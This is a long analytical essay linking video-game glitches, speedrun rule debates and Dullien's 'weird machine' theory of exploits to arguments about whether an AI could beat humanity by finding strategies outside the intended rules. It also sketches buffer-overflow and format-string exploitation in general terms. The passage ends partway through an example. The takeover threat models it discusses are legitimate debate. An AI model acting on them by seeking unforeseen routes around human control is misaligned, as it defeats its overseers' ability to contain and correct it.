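# Intended Rules and Implemented Mechanics: What Game Glitches Show About Action in the Physical World

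## Written rules, working code and the argument about AI

A video game has two sets of rules, the ones its makers intend and the ones its program follows. The makers intend the player to run, jump, open a door with the right key and reach the last level after all the others. The program running on the console responds to every button press, including ones nobody foresaw. The two sets of rules mostly agree. Where they differ, players have walked through walls, skipped most of a story or, in *Super Mario World*, jumped from an early level straight to the closing credits.

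People who argue about artificial intelligence have also taken an interest in these discoveries. Some writers cite ordinary games, especially chess, as evidence that no amount of intelligence makes up for a large enough disadvantage. Others answer that chess is a poor guide because the physical world has no rule sheet, and a clever enough agent could do there what glitch hunters do in games. Whether that answer is right depends on what glitches are, what it takes to find them, and how closely the physical world resembles a game console.

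### Terms

The *intended rules* of a game or other system are what its makers meant users to be able to do, whether or not anyone wrote them down. The *implemented mechanics* are what the code and hardware actually do in response to each input. An agent is anything that chooses what to do, such as a person or a program, and its *action space* is the set of actions open to it in a given situation. A list of those actions based on the intended rules may be much shorter than one based on the implemented mechanics.

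A *glitch* is behaviour in a game that its makers did not intend. Many glitches are harmless flickers on the screen. A *sequence break*, which can save a player time, means reaching part of a game without the steps its makers meant to come first, such as getting past a locked door without the key. The most far-reaching kind of glitch is *arbitrary code execution* (ACE), in which a player uses ordinary inputs such as button presses to make the running program carry out instructions of their choice. This is possible because a console stores both a game's data (the hero's position, the number of lives left) and its instructions as numbers in memory, and the processor treats whatever number it reaches next as an instruction. A player who can arrange the data and then send the processor to it can, in effect, write and run a program with the game controller.

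Many of these finds come from *speedruns*, attempts to finish a game as fast as possible under the rules of a stated category. Some categories allow glitches that others forbid. In a *tool-assisted speedrun* (TAS), the maker doesn't play live but composes the inputs frame by frame on an emulator, a program that imitates the console, and then plays them back. Holden Karnofsky, in *Tool-assisted speedrunning*, describes the result as the fastest playthrough known to be theoretically possible, including glitches and deliberate deaths. Emulators also offer *save states*, stored copies of the machine's whole memory from which play can restart any number of times. This lets the maker of a TAS retry a missed jump from just before it, which a player at a real console can't do.

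### The first move of chess

Chess shows the difference between rules and mechanics with small numbers. White has 20 legal first moves, because each of the eight pawns may advance one or two squares and each of the two knights may jump to either of two squares. But the board starts with 32 pieces and 32 empty squares, so a player can physically move a single piece to an empty square in 32 × 32 = 1,024 ways, of which the rules allow about 2%. That count leaves out lifting a piece off the board, moving two at once or tipping over the table. Nothing in the board or pieces prevents any of this. Players keep to the 20 moves because of the opponent, the arbiter and their own wish to play chess.

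A chess program is stricter because it compares each attempted move with the legal ones and rejects the other 1,004. For anyone who plays through its screen, the intended rules and the implemented mechanics therefore coincide. But the program also has to store the position, often as a line of text. In the usual notation, Black's back row at the start is "rnbqkbnr", with one letter for each piece. Someone who opens the file and changes the "q" to a "1", the sign for one empty square, removes Black's queen without making a move. If the program loads whatever the file contains, it accepts any such edit. The intended rules are the same in every case, but the action space ranges from 20 moves to over a thousand to every position the notation can express, depending on what the player has access to.

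### Games with a piece missing

Chess players have long made an edit of this kind by agreement. When two players differ greatly in strength, the stronger one gives "odds" and starts without some of the pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used this custom to ask how large a material advantage an amateur needs to beat Stockfish 14, a chess engine far stronger than any human. On the Elo scale, which converts rating differences into chances of winning, titotal was rated about 1100 and the engine an estimated 3549. With those ratings, the amateur has one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game.

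titotal won nine games out of ten when Stockfish played without its queen, about half when it played without its two bishops, and about one in fifty when it played without a rook, but lost every game when it played without a knight. At queen odds, titotal avoided gross blunders and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count of piece values, titotal began with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, a surplus of 30%. Once the bishops and knights had been exchanged, the count was 27 to 18, a surplus of 50%, and Stockfish had few pieces left to set traps with. Stockfish may be an easier opponent at these odds than a strong human, because it looks for the best move against good play. A grandmaster playing without a rook could, as titotal remarks, pick the traps that this particular amateur would fall into. Programmers have since released LeelaQueenOdds, an engine designed to play without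 its queen.

The experiment was aimed at an argument by Robert Miles, who explains AI safety to a general audience. Miles had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and concluded that one cannot expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal answered that an amateur can if given an extra queen, and that people would have far more than a queen's worth of extra resources if they caught a rogue AI early.

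Erik Hoel takes the point further in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*. He imagines an AI a hundred times smarter than people at every kind of problem they work on, playing chess with only a king and pawns against a full set. Even a weak player would easily beat it. In the strategy game StarCraft, he suggests, a 30-second head start would probably be enough for the best humans to win consistently. These are thought experiments, unlike the games titotal played, but Hoel uses them to support a larger claim. He treats a lone AI's conquest of the Earth as another strategy game, in which the AI starts with a single unit and humanity's bases already cover the map, and he concludes that no strategy wins it reliably.

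### The argument in four premises

The reply to titotal and Hoel, put as explicitly as possible, runs as follows.

1. Results from games with handicaps hold because the rules confine both sides.
2. Software confines a player only by its implemented mechanics.
3. The physical world has mechanics and no rulebook.
4. So a capable agent in the physical world has the full implemented action space, and the game results do not carry over to it.

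Stockfish's lost games illustrate each step. The engine had no queen and could get one only by moving a pawn to the far end of the board. According to premise 1, it lost because of that restriction. Premise 2 is that the restriction came from the software and did not bind everyone. Using the board editor on the website lichess, titotal had removed the queen and could have put it back, but the engine had no access to the editor. Premise 3 concerns the physical world, where no such software applies. Physical law determines what follows from any action, but it contains no designer's idea of how people should act, so it has no category of moves that work but are illegal.

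Premise 4, the conclusion, joins two claims that a person could accept separately. The first is that every physically possible action is open to a capable agent. The second is that the fate of a chess engine playing a queen down is therefore weak evidence of how such an agent would fare against humanity. Neither is a prediction that the agent would win. The argument is meant to remove a piece of evidence, so someone could accept all of it and still think humanity's chances were good for other reasons.

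### Who has argued this way

The argument in this form combines parts that different people supplied at different times. Jay Bailey drew the link to speedrunning in a short comment on the discussion site LessWrong, proposing the more convoluted glitches as a way to build intuition for "high optimisation pressure", meaning what happens when something searches very hard for whatever will achieve a goal. Bailey recommended two videos. In one, a tool-assisted run of *Super Mario 64* reduces the number of times the player must press the A button by exploiting quirks in the code that no unaided human could use. In the other, a player uses facts about the hardware, outside the game itself, to make a difficult glitch work more consistently.

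Bailey was addressing readers who accept that very capable AI is possible but underrate the distance between a "bug-free" program and a secure one. In Bailey's sense, a bug-free program behaves properly in normal operation, while a secure one also does so when somebody deliberately pushes it towards the narrow states where it would fail. This distinction is close to premise 2, and it helps explain why the gap between rules and mechanics can go unnoticed for years, since ordinary players seldom push a game towards those states.

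The LessWrong post *Speed superintelligence* consists of a related remark by the philosopher Toby Ord. He observed that speed of thought alone allows strategies unlike the usual ones, including the use of glitches that nobody could otherwise exploit. Commenters replied that runs that use such glitches depend as much on rewinding and retrying as on slow, careful play.

Premises 1 and 3 have an older source. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Logical game*, a wiki entry last updated in 2021, distinguishes real-world chess from "logical" chess. In logical chess, the universe consists only of the board and two disembodied players, and the rules of chess are its laws of physics. In real-world chess, a player can also bribe, drug or shoot the opponent, or rearrange the pieces while the opponent looks away. *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, an entry on Arbital, the reference site where Yudkowsky did much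 of his writing on AI alignment, extends the list to a dozen options. The first is a legal one, choosing a move to fool this particular opponent. Others include bribing referees, sabotaging cameras and making circuits work as a radio so that the player can get onto the internet.

*Rich domain* defines a domain as rich relative to human intelligence to the extent that its space of strategies is too large and irregular for people to search out all the best ones, and its known mechanics do not let people easily prove that a given event or goal is out of reach. The entry orders some examples from narrow to rich, starting with logical noughts and crosses, followed by logical chess, then logical Go, and finally noughts and crosses in the real world. A child's game between physical players ranks as richer than Go on an ideal board because the players' surroundings matter more than the difficulty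 of the game. The practical rule that Arbital attaches to this definition is more cautious than premise 4. Under this rule, people should assign at least a one-in-three probability that a superintelligence with any but the most restricted options could find strategies they cannot foresee.

The best-known published argument that humanity would lose such a contest is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their thesis is that people lose control of superhuman AI by default. The sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", takes up the objection that even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics, according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*.

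Yudkowsky and Soares accept that limit but argue that it is very far off. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page of the online supplement, they note that a transistor can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neuron fires about a hundred times. Even if a machine needed a thousand consecutive switches to do the work of one neural spike, it could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. They add that groups of humans have repeatedly used small advantages in science, technology and planning to dominate other groups, citing the Spanish conquistadors. This supports the conclusion that results from evenly ruled games would mislead, but the argument depends on the size of the agent's advantage, whereas Bailey's comparison depends on the looseness of the rules.

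Yudkowsky's *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) returns to chess in a parable about a mediocre club player who cannot believe that anyone is simply better than he is. The visiting master who beats him allows that the possibilities of chess are endless but says "they are not as wide as the Earth". The master says this partly as a courtesy, meaning that one player can be better at everything within chess, while the loser surely knows things about the rest of life that the winner does not. The rest of the story rejects that consolation and suggests that someone can be better across the board in the wider world too.

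### What hangs on the conclusion

Chess is titotal's counterexample to Miles's principle. If the principle covers every contest with a superior opponent, one amateur who wins with an extra queen is enough to refute it. But titotal also grants that the games reveal very little about what would count as a queen's advantage over a real AI, and that secret information, new technology, betrayal and "way more possible strategies" would all favour the cleverer side. Premise 4 makes that concession central. It also matters in practice, because titotal hopes that people can find ways to make humanity's lead in resources overwhelming. If the premise is right, they can measure that lead only against the attacks they have thought of.

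Hoel's argument depends more on the games, since he uses them to support a conclusion about the world itself. He also rejects the assumption that having more possible actions favours the more intelligent player. As strategy games grow more complex, he argues, they become more chaotic, predictions get worse, and numbers and position matter more. In *there is no hard takeoff*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), also argues that the size of the world works against the AI. Programs became superhuman at Go through self-play, but the universe has many orders of magnitude more states than Go, and he doubts that becoming superhuman at the universe makes practical sense. Both camps agree that the world has vastly more possibilities than chess, but they disagree about whether this helps the AI or its opponents.

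Calmer forecasts also cite chess engines. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* draws on how they overtook people. The engines rediscovered many of the openings that people already played, then controlled the centre, guarded the king and attacked weaknesses more consistently than people do. They did not need secret openings that humans had missed. This will not surprise a reader who accepts the four premises, since the engine has the same 20 first moves to choose from in every game. That reader will want to know what the engine would do if it could also access the position file.

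## Are a video game's rules its code or its makers' intentions?

If a chess engine edited the position file, the program would accept the change, but chess players would call it cheating. Whether the engine had broken a rule depends on what counts as a rule in a computer game, and people who study games disagree about that. Some treat the code as the rulebook, so that players may do whatever the program accepts. Others compare the code to the laws of physics and say the rules are what players agree on. Still others think the game's makers decide what the rules are. The dispute bears on premise 2 of the argument about AI, that software confines a player only by its implemented mechanics, because players' agreements may confine them too.

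### Why players accept rules

Much of the debate starts from the definition of game-playing that the philosopher Bernard Suits gave in *The Grasshopper* (1978). According to Suits, players try to bring about a particular state of affairs using only the means that the rules permit, and the rules exclude more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. A golfer who only wanted the ball in the hole would carry it there by hand. Players accept such rules only because the activity could not exist without them, and Suits called this acceptance the *lusory attitude*, from the Latin word for play.

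The philosopher John Searle distinguished *regulative* rules, which govern something that exists anyway, from *constitutive* rules, which make an activity what it is. Mosca (2011), in *Just a Cyberplace*, illustrates the difference with sandcastles and chess. Children build sandcastles without rules, so the rules of a sandcastle contest regulate an existing activity, but nobody could play chess before chess had rules. Searle writes constitutive rules in the form "X counts as Y in C". For example, a carved piece of wood counts as a king in a game of chess. Mosca also takes from the philosopher John Rawls the point that some so-called rules are only descriptions. A pizza recipe describes steps that lead to a pizza, but people can cook one without rules. A list of a game's button presses and their effects resembles the recipe because it describes what will happen but not what anyone ought to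 do.

### Code as the rulebook

*The Game, the Player, the World* (Juul, 2003) argues that computers suit games because a game's rules have to be clear enough that nobody needs to argue about them. Juul defines a game as a rule-based system with a variable and measurable outcome. Some outcomes count as better than others, players make an effort to influence the result and care about it, and they can choose whether it has consequences outside the game. Road traffic and a war fought under the Geneva Convention meet every condition except the last, because their consequences are not optional. The paper describes how video games were already moving beyond this model. In 2019 Juul added the word "classic" to the definition because people had quoted it out of context as a claim about what games must always be.

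Juul also asks what upholds the rules. In card games, he says, human brains do, in sport, brains and the laws of physics do so together, and in a computer game, the processor does so alone. One might conclude that a jump through a wall is legal whenever the program lets it happen. Juul does not draw that conclusion, but others come close to it. Cem Abanazir, writing about e-sports (competitive video gaming), treats the code as the rules and the developer as the rule-maker. Rainforest Scully-Blaker, who studies speedrunning, responds to the complaint that runners pass through impassable walls by saying that any wall they can pass through was coded as passable. A practical advantage of this view is that players can settle any dispute by trying the move, without guessing what a programmer intended.

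Ricksand, in *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly* (2021), raises cheat codes as a problem for the view that a game's rules are its code. Programmers include these secret inputs, which make the hero invincible or let the player start at the last level. The program accepts them, so on this view they are legal, yet speedrunners reject them in every kind of run. Ricksand also borrows an objection from Fred D'Agostino, a philosopher of sport. If playing a game simply means following its rules, then a cheater isn't playing, and it makes little sense to penalise someone who isn't playing. The problem is worse if the rules are the code, because nobody using only a controller could break them, and "cheating" would lose its meaning for those players.

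### Code as physics

The Dutch scholar Johan Huizinga wrote in 1938 that play happens inside a marked-off space where special rules hold. His examples included the tennis court, the card table and the "magic circle". Katie Salen and Eric Zimmerman later made the magic circle a standard idea in game design and also applied it to computer games. Liebe (2008) objects in *There is no Magic Circle* that the circle exists only while players deliberately maintain it. No physical law prevents footballers from kicking the ball into the crowd, but they aim at the goal because they have agreed to play football.

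Liebe's main example is the solitaire game Klondike. Someone who plays it with real cards has to learn the rules and enforce them, and can peek at a hidden card or deal once more than the rules permit. In the Windows version, a black ace dropped on a red nine flies back with an error sound, and the player can't peek or even misdeal by accident. The player doesn't have to agree to follow the rules, so there is no magic circle to maintain. Liebe adds that the code enables more than it restricts, since without it there would be no cards to move. He limits the claim to single-player games and to people who play "without hacking the code".

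DeLeon (2013), in *Rules in Computer Games Compared to Rules in Traditional Games*, makes the same contrast with two races. In the first, he tapes a maze on the floor and offers a signed Atari console to anyone who reaches it within 45 seconds without crossing a line. The runner can step over the tape, and the referee can take a bribe or misread the stopwatch. In the second, the runner has to board a plane before it leaves. Walls and other travellers stand in the way, and the runner doesn't need a sense of fair play to keep from walking through them. DeLeon likens *Pac-Man* to the airport race. The game's walls are even firmer than the airport's, because the player has no way to smash them.

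DeLeon also reverses a comparison that Juul made in a later book, *Half-Real*. The written rules of football cover the pitch, the ball and what players may do, while gravity, wet grass and human anatomy already exist. In a football video game, programmers have to supply all of these, and Juul concluded that they implement the physics on the same level as the rules. DeLeon thinks this is correct but backwards, because programmers implement the rules on the level of physics. If they give outfield players no way to handle the ball, handling it is impossible rather than forbidden. When a sports game does include fouls, it simulates both the foul and the penalty, so fouling becomes another move available to the player, with the penalty as a consequence.

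DeLeon then compares four kinds of constraint. People have to learn the laws of a state and the rules of a board game, can break them, can tell when someone has broken them, and could write them down well enough for others to recreate them. None of this is true of the laws of nature or the code of a computer game. No player can list a game's mechanics in full, which does much to explain glitches. Players have to find the mechanics by experiment, and some of what they find will surprise the programmers.

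Liebe and DeLeon leave little room for such surprises. Liebe writes that only actions that fit the rules are possible, and DeLeon that the controller permits only valid manoeuvres. A solitaire program is simple enough for this to be nearly true. In larger games, it is true of the implemented mechanics but not of the intended rules, and speedrunners exploit the difference. Hemmingsen (2020), in *Code is Law*, extends the physics view to speedrunning. He compares a glitch to the Fosbury Flop, Dick Fosbury's high-jump technique, which soon replaced the older styles. Fosbury broke no rules and only used the laws of physics in a way other jumpers hadn't thought of. A speedrunner who slips through a wall does the same with the laws of the game.

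Hemmingsen admits that video games differ from the physical world in one large way. Programmers write code that is good enough for players who stay within the intended limits, and strange things happen outside those limits. Real physics is complete, and he thinks it unlikely that a rugby player will ever discover how to walk through an opponent or cross the field in a single step. This difference is a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions about the physical world from video games, though Hemmingsen is talking about athletes, who have to rely on their bodies, and not about people who are free to build machines.

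The philosopher Jason Holt objects to the whole comparison on the grounds that code players can't break is not a set of rules, and an activity without rules is not a game. Mosca agrees that such code is not a set of rules, and argues that most video games have none. He contrasts two computer versions of the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. The official one applies each card's effect automatically, while a cheaper unofficial one leaves this to the players, who can make mistakes or cheat. In his view, only the second has rules. He still counts the first as a game, because he thinks whether an activity is a game depends on how the player treats it. Hemmingsen instead answers Holt by arguing that a video game's rules concern the connection between what players do with a controller and what happens in the game world. In football, by contrast, the kick and the goal happen in the same world. The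 most efficient way to reach a video game's closing credits would be to rewrite the game so that it opened with them. Speedrunners give up that efficiency by using the controller, which is the kind of sacrifice Suits described.

DeLeon had already listed rules of this sort. Under these rules, players should use standard controllers, leave the hardware intact, make their own moves, not disturb their opponents, and play the game as released. Players can break all of them, and they often disagree about details, such as whether it is fair to use a controller that fires repeatedly while the player holds a button down.

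### The makers' intentions

The best argument for the makers' intentions is that a game includes directions for how to play it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *The Right Way to Play a Game* (2019), holds that a game is software or cardboard used according to certain rules. Those directions can cover more than single moves, including how often to play, since a heavy strategy game is meant to be played many times and a party game only once. *The Joys of Sniffing Cartridges*, a Tampere University blog post about Nguyen's article, argues that if a game is an artist's expression, people have to play it as prescribed to receive that expression, though they may experiment afterwards.

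Critics of speedrunning make a blunter version of this case. In *Born to Run*, Brewer (2017) reports a Reddit user's argument that *Super Mario 64* runs are illegitimate if they use bugs to get past doors that require a certain number of stars. One door requires 16 stars and another requires 70, so the user thought the makers' intended path was unmistakable. The user also argued that the makers would have removed these bugs if they had had more time.

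Speedrunners have several replies. One is that nobody can know what the developers intended for every action unless the whole team supervises the run. Another draws on the critic Roland Barthes, who argued in 1967 that the meaning of a text belongs to its readers. Hemmingsen doubts that intentions would bind players even if everyone knew them. An author intends the chapters to be read in order, but a reader who skips around breaks no rule. Hemmingsen compares programmers to the builders of a swimming pool, who shape what swimmers can do but don't decide what counts as a race. When developers release an update that removes a popular glitch, runners often keep playing the old version.

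Ricksand defends the appeal to designers' intentions against the objection that nobody can know them. Players can judge from the game itself what a designer would plausibly have meant, without interviewing anyone. This works well enough for a locked door, but less well in *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, where an exploding bomb throws the hero, Link, backwards. The designers plainly meant the blast to do this, but they plainly didn't mean players to jump off a ledge holding a bomb so that the blast would carry them further. The makers' intentions make such a jump a surprise, and without them nobody could say what a glitch is, but they don't show that a player who makes the jump has done anything wrong.

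### How speedrunners decide

In a master's thesis in criminal justice, Brewer studied how runners themselves draw the line. He used grounded theory, in which the researcher builds explanations from the collected material instead of starting from a hypothesis. He contacted 27 people, of whom 15 replied and six gave interviews lasting 16 to 43 minutes. All six were men between 18 and 26, and three were moderators, who check runs before they appear on a leaderboard. He also analysed 45 online threads, 40 of them from Reddit. Brewer was not a speedrunner and did the analysis alone. Six interviews can't show how common an opinion is, but the threads record actual disputes and how they ended.

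His most detailed example is from *Pokémon Red* and *Blue*, where text normally appears letter by letter. Runners found that if they spoke to the owner of a bike shop without a voucher and then pressed B, later text appeared at once, until they opened a menu or certain dialogue boxes. This saved a significant amount of time, and in 2015 they debated on their website whether to allow it. After 35 posts, the staff found that most wanted to. Months later, the question came up again for the category "Any% Glitchless". The code had not changed, but this time a majority of members voted against the trick, on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The moderators then created another category, "No Major Glitches", that allowed it.

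Brewer found the same general pattern in other games. Somebody makes a discovery, and the game's players discuss it. They then accept it, ban it or give it a category of its own, though they can reopen the question later. Brewer argues that skill and popularity bring influence over the rules. One of the two administrators who led the *Pokémon* debate, for example, had over 100,000 followers on the streaming site Twitch. The rules also differ between games. Most communities ban scripts that perform a series of inputs at the press of one key, but some that speedrun the *Half-Life* games allow them.

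Hemmingsen sorts the nearly universal prohibitions into four groups: altered hardware, altered code, deception about the run (such as splicing two recordings together) and cheat codes. The line between a glitch and altered code depends on how the player gets the result. In Brewer's example, a runner who clips through a wall with an accepted technique is playing fairly, but typing a command to get through the same wall is cheating. Hemmingsen likens using a glitch to reading a book's chapters in a new order, and hacking to tearing out pages.

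Neither the code nor the makers' intentions can predict these verdicts, as four cases show.

| What the player does | Does the game respond? | Did its makers intend it? | Do speedrunners accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips through a wall using the controller | Yes | No | Yes, in any% |
| Lets the hero die to restart nearer the goal | Yes | The death, but not this use of it | Often |
| Enters a cheat code | Yes | Yes | No |
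| Tilts the cartridge in the console to cause a glitch | Yes | No | No |

Hemmingsen argues that runners value skill, shared knowledge of the game and, above both, subverting what its makers intended. He draws on cases where these values conflict. In *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City*, runners learned to jump to the credits by hijacking the pointer that determines which instructions the game carries out next, which cut the any% record from about 53 minutes to 12. A glitch in *Ocarina of Time* cut that game's record from 46 minutes to 21. Runners accepted both techniques even though they left less skill to test, so he ranks knowledge above skill. But valuing knowledge can't explain why runners ban cheat codes. They forbid dialing a secret number on the hero's phone in *Grand Theft Auto IV* to restore his health, yet allow a glitch in *Ocarina of Time* that makes Link practically invincible. Hemmingsen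 thinks they treat the two differently because the makers planned the phone number.

This explanation is an inference from the rules, and others would fit them too. Brewer suggests that runners ban cheat codes because the codes are dull to watch, and he found that the community's main values are trust, entertainment and skill. Nobody has tested the two explanations against each other.

### Categories and the trouble with "glitchless"

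The usual speedrun categories are *any%*, in which the runner may take any route to the end and skip as much of the game as possible, and *100%*, which typically requires every optional item and upgrade. "Glitchless" is much harder to define. According to the official rules for glitchless runs of *Ocarina of Time*, nobody can say exactly what a glitch is. The rules list permitted and banned techniques, which players chose by vote.

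Ricksand looks for a principle behind such lists. He begins with a distinction by the YouTuber EZScape, who calls an unintended result a glitch if it comes from an unintended mechanic and an *exploit* if it comes from an intended one. Walking backwards to move faster and riding a bomb blast are exploits. Ricksand then tries three theories from the philosophy of sport. Formalism defines a game by its formal rules, and if those are the code, both glitches and exploits are allowed. Under conventionalism, what is allowed depends on what players agree, so the same run could be a record one year and invalid the next. Under interpretivism, it depends on what the game is meant to test. This would exclude many exploits as well as glitches, since casual players are supposed to avoid explosions and death.

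Ricksand's own proposal is to allow a technique if it doesn't contradict what is true in the game's fictional world. Bombs throw people about in Link's world, so a runner may use a blast to move. He concedes that this test doesn't help with abstract games, and that fans could claim a glitch is magic. It would also disqualify many existing records, which he accepts because he thinks the current rules are arbitrary, based only on a temporary agreement. But the rules of ordinary sports also change by agreement, and runners have kept holding competitions without the principle he wants.

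Hemmingsen writes that "glitchless" in practice means that runners have excluded certain glitches, usually to protect parts of the game they enjoy. *Morrowind* is a role-playing game with nearly 450 quests, yet when he wrote, the record in its "No Major Glitches" category was 4 minutes and 56 seconds. After the pointer trick transformed *Vice City* speedruns, runners created a category without it and kept the any% records. Hemmingsen compares this to swimming, where the front crawl took over freestyle races and breaststroke continued as a separate event.

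A category of this kind is a constitutive rule in Searle's sense. The same button presses count as a record in any% and as an invalid run in another category, although the console responds identically. Premise 2 is therefore true of the software but incomplete as a description of most games people play. "Only mechanics" describes a program by itself, or a player who doesn't care whether anyone else recognises the result. titotal could have given Stockfish its queen back at any time, but didn't because the experiment depended on Stockfish playing without it. Similarly, DeLeon's maze runner can always step over the tape and walk away with the Atari, though DeLeon says he might then call the police.

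## A formal account: the intended machine and the real one

People disagree about whether a player who slips through a wall has broken a rule. Security researchers similarly had no agreed definition of "exploit", though they often used the word. In his 2016 talk *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks*, Thomas Dullien, who worked on exploits for years, listed some informal definitions, including "I recognize an exploit when I see it" and "Magic", and then gave a precise one. His paper *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, published online in 2017 and in a journal in 2020, gives the full version. It describes step by step what happens when a program leaves the path its makers planned. It also proves that a strong attacker can gain almost nothing from attacking one small program, which matters for premise 2, the claim that software confines a player only by its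 implemented mechanics.

### Finite-state machines

A *finite-state machine* has a limited number of states and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input. A push-button ballpoint pen has two states, point in and point out, and one input, a click, which switches it between them. The pen's history makes no difference, because the current state and the click determine the next state. Some machines also produce output, using a second rule that gives the output for each combination of state and input.

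Every program on a real computer fits this description, because real memory is finite. A state of the computer is everything in its memory, together with the line of the program it will carry out next. The diagram for a whole video game exists in principle, although nobody could draw it.

### Simulating the machine one wanted

According to Dullien, a programmer wants a particular machine, such as one that plays legal chess, but has a general-purpose computer. The programmer therefore writes software that makes the computer simulate the machine they want. Dullien calls this the *intended finite-state machine*, or *intended machine* for short. It has no bugs by definition, since it does exactly what its designer wants. Usually nobody has written it down in full. He introduces the concept because nobody can say that a program has gone wrong without some idea of what it should have done.

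Two mappings connect the intended machine to the computer. The first maps each intended state to all the computer states that can represent it. There may be a great many of these, since a program can store a set of passwords, for example, in any order. The second maps a computer state back to the intended state it represents, and it is undefined for the many computer states that represent nothing. Dullien uses these mappings to sort the computer's states into three groups.

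- A *sane* state represents a state of the intended machine.
- A *transitory* state occurs partway through an intended step, and leads to the planned sane state whatever input arrives in the meantime. When a chess program moves a king, it may clear the old square before filling the new one, so for an instant the stored position has no king.
- A *weird* state is any other state.

A programming mistake, a hardware fault or an error in copying the program can put a computer into a weird state. The computer usually keeps running. The program's instructions were written to take it from one sane state to the next, but it now applies them to whatever is in memory.

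### A lock with three bits

In an invented example, an electronic door lock has three intended states: locked, card accepted and open. A valid card moves it from locked to card accepted, the right code then moves it to open, and shutting the door returns it to locked. Each input has no effect in the other two states. The lock's security property is that the bolt draws back only after a valid card and then the right code.

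The designer stores the state in three bits, with a single 1 marking the current state: 100 for locked, 010 for card accepted and 001 for open. Under the update rule, a valid card moves a 1 from the first bit to the second, the right code moves a 1 from the second bit to the third, and shutting the door moves a 1 from the third bit to the first. If there is no 1 to move, nothing happens. The bolt retracts whenever the third bit is 1.

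Three bits can form eight patterns, and five of them represent nothing. The designer never thought about those five, but the update rule applies to them too.

| Stored bits | Intended meaning | After a valid card | After the right code | After the door shuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Locked | 010 | 100 | 100 |
| 010 | Card accepted | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| 001 | Open | 001 | 001 | 100 |
| 110 | None | 010 | 101 | 110 |
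| 101 | None | 011 | 101 | 100 |
| 011 | None | 011 | 001 | 110 |
| 111 | None | 011 | 101 | 110 |
| 000 | None | 000 | 000 | 000 |

Suppose the door is locked and a fault changes the second bit, so that 100 becomes 110. A former employee has handed in the card but still knows the code, and types it. The rule moves the 1 in the second place to the third, giving 101, and the bolt draws back. When the door shuts, the 1 in the third place moves to the first, which already holds a 1, so the lock returns to 100. It works normally again, and its memory holds no trace of what happened.

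The intruder could also make the fault last. In the intended machine, a card has no effect on an open door. In the real one, if somebody holds a valid card to the lock while the door is open at 101, the pattern becomes 011. Shutting the door then gives 110, and the code alone will open it again.

The effect of a fault depends on which bit it changes. If the third bit of 100 changes, the bolt draws back at once. If the first bit changes, the lock holds 000 and never responds again. This weird state is a nuisance, but the door stays shut, so the security property still holds.

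### Inputs as instructions

The table's last five rows describe a machine that nobody designed, which Dullien calls a *weird machine*. It carries out the intended transitions on weird states, starting when the computer enters a weird state and stopping if the computer returns to a sane or transitory one. Its instructions are the inputs. Programmers ordinarily think of the code and the contents of memory as the program and the input as data, but an attacker can think of the input as the program and everything else as the data it works on. The two views are mathematically equivalent. The attacker's view makes little practical difference while inputs can only move the computer among sane and transitory states, but it matters a great deal once the computer is in a weird state.

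Dullien defines exploitation as a process in which the attacker picks a suitable sane state to start from, gets the computer from there into a weird state, and sends inputs that drive the weird machine until a stated security property fails. An *exploit* is the program made up of those inputs, which for the lock is one instruction long.

Most exploits are harder to write. The instructions arise by accident from how the code interacts with a particular fault, and they are usually awkward to use. An attacker has to work out what each one does, without knowing in advance how many states there are or whether any of them is useful. Some of this work can be reused. In his 2016 talk, Dullien noted that successive versions of a program tend to contain similar weird machines, so attackers specialise in one target and build up libraries of working pieces.

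The term is older than his definition. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*, a page of papers on the subject, traces it to a 2009 talk. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) describes how attackers came to think this way. Early attacks often sent a program more text than it had reserved memory for. The excess overwrote neighbouring memory, including the address of the next instructions to run, and the attacker used this to direct the computer to code hidden in the text. In 1997 a programmer known as Solar Designer showed that attackers could use code already in the target instead of supplying their own. By 2000 others were combining pieces of existing code into longer programs.

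An attacker can borrow even the C language's standard printing function as an instruction for changing memory. The function takes a line of text containing codes that begin with a percent sign, most of which insert a value into the text. The code %n, however, writes the number of characters printed so far into memory. An attacker who controls the text can choose this number by changing how much the function prints, and can also influence the address where the number is written.

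Bratus and colleagues compare a working exploit to a mathematical proof by construction. People trust a system because they believe it cannot perform certain computations, and the exploit makes it perform one of them. Anyone can check the proof by running the exploit. The jump to the credits in *Super Mario World* is a proof of this kind. However, failing to find an exploit does not prove that the system cannot perform those computations.

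### Patterns and reachable states

The Super Nintendo, which runs *Super Mario World*, has 128 kilobytes of main memory. That is 128 × 1,024 × 8 = 1,048,576 bits, which can form 2^1,048,576 patterns, a number with 315,653 digits. Very few of these patterns can be sane. If a game uses one byte, which can take 256 values, to store something with three intended values, at most 3 in 256 patterns are sane, whatever the rest of memory contains. With ten such bytes, the share is at most one in 20 billion billion.

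That number doesn't measure the size of a player's action space. The lock had a usable fault with only three bits, and a game with a million bits might have none that a player can reach. In a later blog post, *Our misuse of "Turing completeness" and "weird machine" is harmful and confusing*, Dullien objects to papers that advertise an attack by showing that the weird machine could in principle compute anything. He argues that exploitability depends on which states an attacker can reach through the available interactions. A defender who limits those states makes exploitation impossible, however many other patterns the memory could hold.

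### One program written twice

Dullien's main example is a machine that stores secrets. A user sends it a password and a secret, both non-zero 32-bit numbers, and it stores the pair. If someone later sends the same password, it prints the secret and deletes the pair. It holds at most 5,000 pairs, and prints 0 if the user sends a zero or the store is full.

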